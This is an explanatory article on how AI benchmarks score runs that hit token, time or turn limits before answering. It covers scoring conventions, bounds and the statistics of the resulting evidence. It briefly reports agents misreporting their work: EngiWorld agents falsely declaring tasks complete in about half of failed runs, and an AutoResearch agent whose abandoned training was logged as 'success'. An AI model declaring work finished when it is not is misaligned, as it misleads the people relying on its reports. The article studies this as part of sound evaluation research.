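# Wrong or unfinished: what cut-off runs show about an AI model's capability

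## How a run ends and what the evaluator sees

A run, or attempt at a task, is cut off when it reaches a limit before the AI model gives a final answer. This is common in tests of language models that reason at length or use software tools, because evaluators cap the text, time or money each attempt may use. A cut-off run is less clear evidence of a model's ability than a wrong answer, because the model might have gone on to answer correctly, answer wrongly or never finish. Many benchmarks record a failure in every case. Developers and governments use test scores to judge what a model can do, and sometimes whether it can do something dangerous, so it matters how much of a low score comes from unfinished runs.

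Language models read and write text as tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model writes one token at a time, so the token count is a useful measure of how long it has worked. In the simplest tests, the model receives a question, writes out its reasoning and answers, all in one reply. In other tests, the model has to repair a program or break into a practice computer system, and it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and the loop repeats. Each reply by the model is a turn. The model and its scaffold together make an agent.

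A run, or trajectory, is one attempt by a model or agent at one task, including everything it wrote and did. A scorer, which may be a few lines of code, a second model or a person, then judges the run. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The distinction matters for cut-off runs because an agent that never announced an answer may still have left working code. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed when the scorer graded the state the agent had left.

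### Why evaluators set limits, and on what

The budget is the most a run may use before the evaluator's software stops it. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, gives two practical reasons for having one. A model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing, and a command it issues can take extremely long or hang indefinitely. Inspect offers six limits on a run, and the settings below are examples from the manual.

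| Limit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Time since the run began | 15 minutes |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting | 10 minutes |
| Messages | Everything in the conversation, including tool output | 30 |
| Turns | Replies by the model | 300 |
| Tokens | By default, all tokens read and written | 500K |
| Cost | Dollars, from token use and prices | $2.00 |

Clock time exceeds working time when a run has to wait. A model provider that receives too many requests turns some away, and the software must try again later. A run may also queue for a free slot on a shared machine, or sit idle until a person approves a command. Inspect subtracts such waiting to get working time. Suppose a run has lasted 15 minutes, nine of them spent on retries. A 15-minute clock limit ends it after six minutes of work, whereas a ten-minute working limit would leave it four more. Under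 the clock limit, the score therefore depends partly on how busy the provider was. But Inspect doesn't count some work that goes on during a wait, such as background processes, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. For this reason, the manual advises setting a clock limit as well.

Evaluators also choose which tokens count toward a token limit. An agent normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and the default limit counts those tokens each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, a budget of 500,000 runs out at about the 32nd turn, when the model has written at most 32,000 tokens. An evaluator can instead count only the written tokens or give the read ones a lower weight, so two evaluators who both report "500,000 tokens" may have allowed very different amounts of work.

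Every model also has a context window, the most text it can take in at once. A long run can fill the window before it uses up any budget the evaluator chose. In the standard scaffold described in Inspect's *ReAct Agent*, a full window ends the run by default. Context compaction lets the run continue by replacing earlier turns with something shorter, usually a summary. With the default settings in Inspect's *Compaction*, it starts when the conversation reaches 90% of the window. A model then replaces the old turns with a note covering the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps. Other versions delete old reasoning and all but the last three tool results, or drop the oldest fifth of the messages.

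The log keeps the full history, so an evaluator can later read material that was no longer in the model's context. When OpenAI does the compacting, however, it returns the compacted history in encrypted form, so the evaluator cannot read what the model was working from. Compaction removes one cause of cut-off runs, but it may also add wrong answers, since a summary can omit a detail the task depended on.

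### The ways a run can end

A run that ends in an answer is complete, whether the answer is correct or wrong. In agent tests, the model usually marks its own run as finished. In Inspect, for example, the loop continues until the model calls a "submit" tool.

Other runs hit a limit. *Harbor*, a framework for running many agent benchmarks, has a rubric for recognising them. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the signs include a running time within about 5% of the budget and a last message in which the agent announces a step it never took. Under the rubric, a grader can mark a run as both timed out and wrong, because the unfinished work may already contain a clear error.

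A model can also stop on its own without giving an answer. It may refuse the task, return nothing, or report that it has failed. Sometimes it simply fails to call a tool, and the standard scaffold in Inspect then sends a message telling it to continue or submit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that started training a model, asked its scaffold to wake it later, and ended its session. The session closed before the wake-up came, and the machine shut down during training. The log showed "success" because the process had exited cleanly.

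Finally, the infrastructure can fail, for example when the provider's server goes down or the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works) crashes. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded such runs from its Terminal-Bench analysis, where they made up roughly 27% of all the initial trials.

Whether a cut-off run counts as the agent's failure or the machine's is partly a matter of convention. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of speeding up programs, counts running out of memory or time as the agent's failure, but not cancellations by the infrastructure. After an interruption, it may continue the run with the history intact and a fresh eight-hour limit. In one snapshot of its records, 10 of 91 such continued runs took more than eight hours in total, so the agent had more time than in an uninterrupted run. A slow machine can also cause timeouts that look like the agent's fault. Anthropic's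 *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine set-up can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Terminal-Bench responded in version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then choosing settings that did not affect the final scores. The new version has fewer timeouts, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the cap on output tokens.

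The split of failures among these endings varies a good deal, so the ratio of wrong to unfinished runs in one test can't be applied to another. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, sorted 3,366 failed runs. In 49.3% the agent wrongly declared the task complete, in 44.6% it reached the turn limit, in 5.0% it declared failure, in 1.1% it reached the time limit, and in 0.1% the desktop was closed or restarted. The split also depended on the interface. In the main evaluation, turn limits accounted for 35.9% of failures when agents typed commands and 55.3% when they worked through windows and menus.

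### What a pass/fail score merges

A pass/fail score is usually zero for a wrong answer, a cut-off run and a run in which the model stopped without answering. When a run hits a limit, Inspect ends it early and scores whatever it has produced, "nearly always" as incorrect. Inspect has separate labels for an incorrect answer and for no answer, but according to its *Scoring Policy*, both become 0.0 and the default averaging discards the label. Inspect normally sends refusals to the scorer too.

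Infrastructure faults are handled differently. By default, Inspect leaves a crashed run unscored, which excludes it from the average, as its *Handling Errors* explains. Suppose one run is correct, one is wrong, one crashes, and one gets an unreadable verdict from the grading model. The reported accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two runs count. If the evaluator chooses to score the crashed run on its partial state and the scorer marks it incorrect, accuracy falls to 1/3. Evaluators can instead retry crashed runs, but this can favour the kinds of task that trigger crashes, because those tasks get extra attempts. Some studies use more than one rule. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from some of its analyses but counts every unscored run as unsuccessful when it compares scaffolds.

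The lost distinctions can usually be recovered from the logs, but not from the headline accuracy alone. Inspect's log format, for example, has separate fields for the limit and the error that halted a run, along with the run's total and working time.

How much this can hide is plain from a study of mathematical reasoning. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, gave competition problems to ten models, with a cap of 4,096 output tokens per run. Two of the models, each with 13,870 runs on the evaluation problems, had nearly the same success rate: 87.3% for Qwen3 14B and 88.2% for Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen3 14B failed by giving 1,625 wrong answers and hitting the cap 130 times. Qwen3.5 9B gave only 285 wrong answers and hit the cap 1,350 times. Pass/fail scoring makes the two look alike, yet a larger budget could change the second model's score far more than the first's. (Whether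 it would is a separate matter, and the counts alone cannot settle it.)

### Three runs at one problem

One problem from the same study is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. A shortcut is to narrow down the primes to test. If an odd prime p divides this number, then 2019⁸ leaves remainder −1 on division by p, and 2019¹⁶ leaves remainder 1. So 16 divides p − 1, and the only candidates are primes one greater than a multiple of 16, beginning with 17 and 97. 17 does not divide the number. On division by 97, 2019 leaves remainder 79, and repeated squaring gives remainders of 33, 22 and 96. Since 96 is equivalent to −1 here, 97 divides the number and is the answer.

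Jiang and colleagues print three runs by one small model, Qwen3 8B:

- The first run used the shortcut, checked the candidates and gave 97 after 1,478 tokens.
- The second began with the same shortcut but made a slip in the first squaring. It took the remainder of 6,241 (79 squared) as 13 instead of 33, rejected 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. 353 does not divide the number.
- The third tried small primes one by one. It was still calculating modulo 43 when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens, and it left no answer.

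Let T be the length at which a run would have ended by itself, and J whether its answer would have been right. The first run ended at T = 1,478 with a right answer, and the second ended at T = 3,032 with a wrong one. The third record shows only that T is beyond the cap. Statisticians call such a record right-censored, meaning we know only that the run lasted at least until observation stopped.

If the model was going through the odd primes in order, 43 was the thirteenth and 97 would have been the twenty-fourth, so at an even pace the run needed about 3,500 more tokens. But the model might have found the shortcut within the next hundred tokens and finished soon after. It might also have begun to repeat itself, as models sometimes do, and never finished.

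It is also unclear whether the cut-off run would have reached the right answer. The method was slow but sound, and it would have led to 97 if every calculation had been correct. But the last recorded line gives the remainder of 2019⁸ modulo 43 as 14, when it is actually 41. This error did no harm, because 43 divides 2019⁸ + 1 only if the remainder is 42, so both figures rule it out. A similar error at 97 could have made the model miss the answer, as happened in the second run, and one at an earlier prime could have produced a false factor. The other two runs don't settle the question, because the same model got the problem right once and wrong once. They also don't show how often the model succeeds, because the study picked the three runs as illustrations.

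Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a standard distinction of the same kind. An episode terminates when it reaches a state after which nothing more can happen, such as a lost game. A time limit truncates an episode that could have continued. Many learning methods keep an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s, and adjust it towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. After termination the target is r alone, because no further reward is possible, but after truncation the second term should stay. A learner that drops it will undervalue promising states where episodes happened to be cut off. If the deadline is part of the task, however, as in a game that lasts sixty seconds, running out of time counts as termination. *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulator for embodied agents, credits an agent with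 success if it meets the goal on the same step as it reaches a limit, and treats the run as truncated if it has not met the goal by then. Runs spoiled by an infrastructure fault are replaced.

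## Which capability is being measured

Whether a cut-off run should count against a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to stop its agents after ten minutes wants to know how often they succeed in that time, so a run still going at ten minutes has failed. The same run may provide almost no evidence to someone asking whether the model could find a security flaw if an attacker paid for a month of searching.

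### Three success rates

Let T again be the length at which a run would end by itself. Jiang and colleagues describe a model at any budget B by three probabilities:

- F1(B), that the run has ended with a correct answer by B
- F2(B), that the run has ended with a wrong answer by B
- S(B), that the run is still unfinished at B, so that T is greater than B

Leaving aside refusals and crashes, every run is in exactly one of these states, so F1(B) + F2(B) + S(B) = 1.

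This gives three success rates. Success within the budget is F1(B), and most benchmarks report an estimate of it. Ample-budget success is the limit of F1(B) as B grows. It can be well below 1, because some runs end in a wrong answer and others would never end. Completed-only accuracy is the chance that an answer is right, given that the model produced one. It equals F1(B) / (F1(B) + F2(B)), where the denominator is the chance of finishing within the budget.

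Success within the budget therefore equals the completion rate times completed-only accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break down the scores of 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, lists a series of conditional changes (for example, the people in green socks switch to another kind of music), and asks about one person's final state. The puzzle and the reply together could use up to 32,768 tokens. The results for four of the models follow.

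| Model | Correct within budget | Completed | Correct among completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 98% | 78% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46% | 79% | 58% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 6% | 100% | 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini have about the same success rate within the budget, but Gemini's accuracy on completed runs is 19 points higher. Their success rates with an ample budget are unknown. If Gemini's unfinished runs would have gone as well as its finished ones, a larger budget would put it far ahead, but the unfinished runs may have been on harder puzzles. Phi-4-reasoning-plus finished about as often as Gemini and got 42% of its finished runs wrong, so a low completion rate alone does not show that a model is strong but short of tokens. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that completion rates apply to the stated budget and not to the model in general, since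 a model with a larger context window might finish more often if the cap were set for that model.

Completed-only accuracy also describes a different set of runs at each budget. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The model finishes the easy ones in 1,000 tokens and gets 95% right, and finishes the hard ones in 10,000 tokens and gets 40% right. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, only the easy tasks produce answers, so completed-only accuracy is 95% and success within the budget is 47.5%. With 20,000 tokens, every run finishes and both figures are 67.5%. The larger budget raises success within the budget by 20 points and lowers completed-only accuracy by 27.5, although the model hasn't changed. The same can easily happen in real tests, because long runs are often the ones that go wrong. Among the finished CogniLoad runs, those with wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long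 as those with correct ones.

Even F1(B) can mean two things. An evaluator can let every run continue to a high limit and count how many had succeeded by B, or set the limit at B and tell the model. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, notes that the two methods are comparable only if an agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. People work differently when they have a day for a job than when they have a week. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in the discussion under *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points to GPT-5, which in METR's tests left part of the work until its budget was nearly gone. Counting its successes at an earlier point makes it look worse than it might have been if it had been given a small budget and told about it.

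### Whether efficiency belongs to ability

Psychologists had this argument earlier about timed exams. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the task difficulty at which they have an even chance of success "in infinite time", which is close to ample-budget success. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, reject that definition for exams with a real time limit. They argue that the instructions imply a working speed, and that the exam should measure the best a person can do at that speed. People generally do worse when they hurry, so a pupil who worked too slowly to reach the last questions probably did better on the earlier ones than they would have at the proper pace. In that case, marking only the questions they reached overstates their ability. Large testing programmes treat unreached questions differently. The American NAEP ignores them, while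 the international PISA survey counts them as wrong when scoring pupils.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova also draw speed-ability curves for three imaginary test-takers. The curves cross, so which test-taker does best depends on how fast the exam requires them to work. The ranking of two AI models can likewise change as the budget grows.

In AI, the main argument for counting efficiency as part of ability is that brute force can solve problems without intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduces a set of puzzles that people find manageable and AI systems found hard. ARC Prize accepts that exhaustive search could eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited resources, but denies that this would be true intelligence, and it reports a cost alongside every score. The argument is convincing when a solver can check its own answers. For example, a program that tries every ten-digit number will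 open any lock with a ten-digit code. More generally, if a problem has finitely many candidate answers and the solver can test each one, trying them all will eventually succeed. Ample-budget success is then 1 even for a program with no insight, so the measure cannot distinguish that program from an expert.

Language models can do something similar by attempting a problem thousands of times and keeping an attempt that passes a check. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls an exponential rise in cost the signature of brute force, but allows that refined methods sometimes have it too. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3, which at its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 for an ARC-AGI puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

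*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, argues against adding resource limits to such a definition, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, and someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. They would not consider a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

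The rat example seems right that doing a task with few resources is not the same as being able to do harder tasks. But it doesn't address a search that would take longer than the age of the universe, which is the case that troubles the other side. In practice, the two sides differ less than they appear to. An evaluator worried about misuse has little reason to care whether a model finds a password by insight or by trying every possibility, since the account opens either way. The evaluator does need to know whether anyone has the resources to complete the search, so the two sides still have to settle how much time and computing power to allow.

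### What budget would be fair

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's Joel Becker says a model has had "adequate" labor if it could use tokens until its performance reached a plateau or, if cost matters, until it had cost more than a human doing the same task. Several benchmarks don't give models that much. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the benchmark's creator estimates that a task would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labor, while agents spend at most a few dollars. On PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a model for a particular test, and some stop after two to four hours, although longer runs tend to score higher. A higher limit alone would not help those agents,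 because they stopped before reaching the current one.

The claim that scores on these three would rise a great deal is mostly a forecast. Becker's best evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Scores there kept rising as agents made more attempts, although METR's staff had expected returns to diminish quickly. Scores within a single attempt did typically level off, and the continued rise came from making many short attempts and keeping the best. This works because RE-Bench agents can usually see their scores as they go. Where scores level off therefore depends on how the agent uses its budget as well as on the model, so any plateau an evaluator finds is specific to the scaffold tested.

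A budget tied to human cost has the advantage of growing with the task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The same token limit can therefore be more than enough for one task and far too low for another. Greenblatt proposes measuring an agent's spending as a fraction of the human cost, so that an agent that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long counts as equally efficient. The charts in Greenblatt's post use invented data, so they illustrate the proposal but don't test it.

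In its review, METR treats a model's score as a function of expenditure, which may be money, tokens or time. If the score is the chance of success on a task, the function is called F1. METR then sorts the measures that evaluators can take from the function, including these six.

| Measure | Definition | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | Score at one chosen budget | Scores still rise at high budgets |
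| Score at practical plateau | Score once further spending adds little | The curve never flattens |
| Expenditure at fixed score | Least spending that reaches a target | The model never reaches the target |
| Time horizon | Human time for tasks on which the agent succeeds half the time | The method does not fully specify the agent's budget |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest equal budget at which the agent matches or beats a human | The agent wins at every budget |
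| Human-relative cost | Human cost divided by agent cost for the same score | The ratio can change with the score chosen |

The measures do not include accuracy on completed runs alone. The review says that when agents may decline to answer, the success rate among attempted answers is not enough, because it doesn't reflect how many tasks the agent attempted.

METR (2026) tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind past entries, METR put the human cost of each 1% speed-up at very roughly $2,500. Agents that started from a March 2026 record had expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000, in tests that spent more than $10,000. An agent past its horizon has spent more than a human would for the same improvement, so by Becker's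 cost standard it has had a fair chance, even if its score is still rising slowly. METR adds that the vague budget behind time horizons matters little while agents level off far below human cost, but more once they are still improving at that level of spending.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the researcher Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish performance as a curve over computing power instead of a single number. This only postpones the choice of budget, because anyone deciding whether to release a model must still judge how much computing power its users could apply.

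### How much evidence a cut-off run carries

A cut-off run is a failure like any other if an evaluator is measuring success within the budget, but it is indirect evidence of whether the model would succeed with an ample budget. Here, a model is "able" if it would usually solve the task with an ample budget, and "unable" if it never would. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a run hits the cap if the model is able, divided by the probability that it does if the model is unable.

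Suppose an able model would hit the cap in 60% of runs and an unable one in 90%. A cut-off run is then 1.5 times as likely from the unable model (0.9/0.6), so an evaluator who began with even odds should move only to 60% for "unable". A wrong answer could be stronger evidence. If the able model is right in 38% of runs and wrong in 2%, while the unable model is wrong in all of its remaining 10%, a wrong answer is 5 times as likely from the unable model (0.10/0.02). Recording both cut-off runs and wrong answers as "fail" loses this difference, and each fail is then only about 1.6 times as likely from the unable model.

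A cut-off run can also be evidence that a model is more capable. In the CogniLoad results, MiMo-7B-RL finished almost every run and was nearly always wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the better model, left 23% unfinished. A cut-off run from one of these two models therefore almost certainly came from Gemini. The mathematics runs that Jiang and colleagues collected show a similar split between the weaker models, which mostly failed with wrong answers, and several of the stronger ones. So an evaluator can't assume that a cut-off run counts against a model without some idea of how models that lack the capability behave on the task.

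At a ratio of 1.5 to 1 per run, ten cut-off runs would multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 for "unable", if they were independent, which would be fairly strong evidence. But cut-off runs give no evidence about ability if the task needs more tokens than the budget allows. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under a limit of 10 million, such models would all hit the cap unless they gave up first, whether or not they could have finished with more. The probability of a cut-off is then 1 for both able and unable models, so the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many runs there are.

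Usually the evaluator doesn't know whether the task fits the budget, and this is what spoils the multiplication. Say there is an even chance that it is too long, in which case every run hits the cap. If it does fit, an able model hits the cap in 20% of runs and an unable one in 80%. For a single run this gives the same figures as before:

- Able: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6
- Unable: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

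The probability of ten cut-off runs in a row is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.50, if the model is able, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.55, if it is unable. The ratio is about 1.1 to 1, which is lower than the ratio for one run and far below the 58 to 1 that multiplying gave. If the task fitted the budget, even an unable model would probably have stopped with some answer in ten tries, so the streak mainly suggests that the task is too long for the budget.

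More generally, let w be the probability that the task does not fit the budget. An able model has every run cut off with probability at least w, so however many cut-off runs there are, the likelihood ratio of "unable" to "able" cannot exceed 1/w, which is 2 in this example.

Runs of the same task can share more than its length, such as an ambiguous instruction or a trick that the model keeps missing. Jiang and colleagues collected ten runs per question from each model, and they keep all the runs of a question together whenever they split or resample the data. They also predict the success of repeated attempts with a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary between questions instead of treating every attempt as an independent draw at the average rate. An evaluator who has ten cut-off runs of the same task would usually learn more from one run at a much larger budget than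 from an eleventh at the old budget.

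## Three ways to score a cut-off run

An evaluator can count cut-off runs as wrong, leave them out, or report a range. The range goes from the score with every cut-off run counted as wrong to the score with every one counted as right. An invented test shows how much the choice can matter. A model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, once each.

| Tasks | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
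| Easy | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Hard | 16 | 24 | 60 |

Counting the 70 cut-off runs as wrong gives 97 correct out of 200, or 48.5%. Leaving them out gives 97 out of 130, or 74.6%. The worst-case bounds are 48.5% with all 70 wrong and 83.5% with all 70 correct.

The success rate within the budget is 48.5%, and no data are missing, because a run that hit the limit has failed. Success with an ample budget depends on how the 70 cut-off runs would have ended. If 5 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones would have reached a correct answer, the true figure is 114 out of 200, or 57%.

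Counting cut-off runs as wrong assumes none of them would have succeeded, so it can only understate success with an ample budget. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the completed runs. This overstates success if long runs tend to go wrong, as they do here. It understates success in the rarer case where a model guesses quickly at tasks it can't do and works longest on tasks it eventually solves. The bounds assume nothing about the cut-off runs, but in this example they are 35 points apart.

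### Whether the missing runs resemble the rest

Statisticians distinguish three situations, in terms that go back to work by Donald Rubin in the 1970s:

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one has nothing to do with the task or the result. A disk fault that erased a random tenth of the logs would be an example.
- Outcomes are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the difficulty of the task. Among equally difficult tasks, the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others.
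- Outcomes are missing not at random if the lost runs would have done better or worse than the others even on tasks that look alike in the records.

In the invented test, the limit stopped 60% of the hard runs but only 10% of the easy ones. The outcomes are therefore not missing completely at random, and 74.6% is not a fair estimate. If outcomes were missing at random given difficulty, the evaluator could average the success rates for easy tasks (81 of 90) and hard tasks (16 of 40). This gives 65%, which is lower because the hard tasks regain their full weight. The true figure is lower still. The cut-off runs on hard tasks would have succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the completed ones, so these outcomes are missing not at random.

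A token cap often cuts off runs that would have done worse than the completed ones. It removes the longest runs, and even on a single task those are often the ones where the model has made a mistake or lost its way. The evaluator can't tell from the completed runs how much worse the cut-off ones would have done, and has to make an assumption or collect more data, for example by letting some of the cut-off runs continue.

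### Counting them as wrong

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns against trusting a score before checking how often runs hit the token cap. Evaluators often copy the cap from a test of models that don't reason at length. A reasoning model then runs out of tokens before it reaches the answer line, and its reported accuracy becomes "an artifact of your token budget". The guide recommends raising the cap and measuring again.

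Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, defend the opposite choice for their own test, which asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention certain statements. Two small Qwen models had 17 responses that used up all 32,768 tokens without giving final labels. The researchers counted these as wrong because they wanted to measure how often a single attempt produces a usable decision. They consider a larger token limit or a policy of retrying to be a separate configuration, which needs its own score and costs. This is a sound argument for measuring success within the budget, whereas the guide's warning is about using that score as a measure of ability.

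A single cut-off run can also count as many wrong answers. In the main test, each request asked for 17 labels about one contract, and the smaller Qwen model ran out of tokens on six requests. As a result, 102 of its 2,091 judgments (4.9%) were scored as wrong, although it never gave an answer to any of them. Zhang and colleagues do separate missing labels from wrong ones in another part of the study, where they count how often a model repeats the same wrong label and don't count a missing label as a repeated error.

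Counting cut-off runs as wrong can also change the shape of a result. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) had GPT-5 add binary numbers of various lengths with its reasoning set to medium. Depending on the input format, 3% to 25% of responses ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. This happened most often at intermediate lengths. As a result, in three of the four formats, accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers grew longer. Leaving out the cut-off responses would raise accuracy at some intermediate lengths by up to 58 points. A reader who saw only the accuracy curve might look for a reason that medium-length numbers are hard to add, when much of the dip came from the token limit. The model's overall grade on each task would be the same whether cut-off responses were counted as wrong or left out.

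### Leaving them out

Leaving out cut-off runs raises a score whenever some of the completed runs are correct, because it removes failures from the denominator. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of paired science problems, reports that Qwen3 32B's accuracy rose from 37% to 54% when only the 194 of 288 items with valid responses were counted. The paper cites this rise as confirmation that the invalid responses were concentrated on harder items. But 37% of 288 is about 107 correct answers, and 107 out of 194 is 55%. Accuracy would have risen about this much even if the dropped items had been of average difficulty, so the rise isn't evidence that they were harder.

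Excluding cut-off runs also leaves each model with a different set of tasks. *LatentMD* (2026) tests for errors at the boundaries of text formatted in Markdown, and leaves out responses that hit a cap of 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12–13% of its responses this way, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost none. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 19.2%, and the study removed it from the main comparison because its remaining sample was too different from the others. The exclusions are reasonable because a cap that falls inside a block of code leaves a formatting error that the model might not have made. But long responses also have more places to go wrong, so excluding them may favour the wordiest models.

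*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for one model. The benchmark tests whether a model correctly chooses when to act on a request, when to ask a question first, and when to propose relaxing a requirement. Token limits left GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without a complete response on 185 of 8,640 tasks. The benchmark also groups the tasks in sixes and reports how often a model decides all six correctly.

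| What must be correct | Cut-off counted wrong | Cut-off left out | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single task | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| All six in a group | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

For single tasks, the choice of scoring method changes the score by about two points. But Li and colleagues warn against treating the completed responses as an unbiased sample, because 149 of the 185 cut-offs came from the largest tasks.

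For groups of six, leaving out the incomplete ones gives a score above the upper bound, so the score must be too high. The cut-offs affected 144 of the 1,440 groups. In 120 of these, the model had already made a wrong decision on another task, so the group had failed whatever the missing response would have been. Dropping incomplete groups removes these 120 known failures. This can inflate any score that requires several successes in a row, such as a reliability test in which an agent must pass every attempt. Even a few cut-offs can affect such a score, since missing responses on about 2% of the tasks left 10% of the groups incomplete here.

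### Replacing them with fresh runs

Evaluators also commonly discard a cut-off run and start another. The results then contain a completed run for every task and no sign of the cut-offs, but the score is higher than the success rate within the stated budget.

For a single task, F1 is the chance of a correct answer within the budget and S is the chance of a cut-off. If the evaluator replaces a cut-off run only once, the chance of recording a correct answer is F1 + S × F1. If the evaluator keeps replacing runs until one is complete, the chance is F1 / (1 − S), which is completed-only accuracy for that task. If all the hard tasks in the invented test are alike, each has an F1 of 16% and an S of 60%. The recorded success rate on them rises from 16% to 25.6% with one replacement and to 40% with unlimited replacements. With unlimited replacements, a hard task takes 2.5 attempts on average, but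 the evaluator reports only the tokens used in the last one.

Replacing each cut-off run until one finishes, on both kinds of task, gives 65% for the whole test, compared with 48.5% within the budget and 57% with an ample one. The estimate that assumed outcomes were missing at random was also 65%, but the assumption is harder to spot here because the published results no longer contain any missing outcomes. A user who also plans to retry would benefit from doing so, but it would be fairer to describe the score as success within a larger budget that includes the discarded attempts.

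Replacement runs sometimes use different settings. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models questions about who invented things such as the radio and the telephone. Two reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering, so the researchers turned off reasoning for both and generated the answers again. Almost all the new answers were complete. The study doesn't score answers as right or wrong, so there was no accuracy figure to inflate. However, its findings for these two models apply to them with reasoning turned off.

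Li and colleagues raised the limit instead. Of the responses they kept from GPT-OSS-120B, 3,609 had a limit of 2,048 tokens, 3,393 had 3,072 and 1,638 had 6,144. They never used correctness to choose between answers, and they say the results do not describe a run at a single fixed budget. A rerun can also correct a fault in the test. Zhang and colleagues note that the team running the mathematics benchmark MathArena considers switching providers when frequent cut-offs suggest that the current one has imposed its own limit.

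### When bounds settle a ranking

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers with missing data should first work out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing part. Let q be the unknown share of cut-off runs that would have ended in a correct answer. Ample-budget success is then

F1(B) + q × S(B),

where F1(B) is again the chance of a correct answer within the budget and S(B) the chance of a cut-off. Setting q to 0 gives the lower bound, which equals the score with cut-off runs counted as wrong. Setting q to 1 gives the upper bound, which is 1 minus the rate of wrong answers. The distance between them equals the cut-off rate. Making more runs at the same budget reduces the sampling error in both bounds but doesn't bring them closer together.

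The mathematics runs collected by Jiang and colleagues show what we can conclude from the bounds. Each AI model made 13,870 runs, each capped at 4,096 tokens. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a competing-risks model to these runs.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Completed-only accuracy | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 78.0% | 77.9–78.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12,115 | 1,625 | 130 | 88.2% | 87.3–88.3% |
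| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 97.7% | 88.2–97.9% |
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.6% | 97.3–97.6% |

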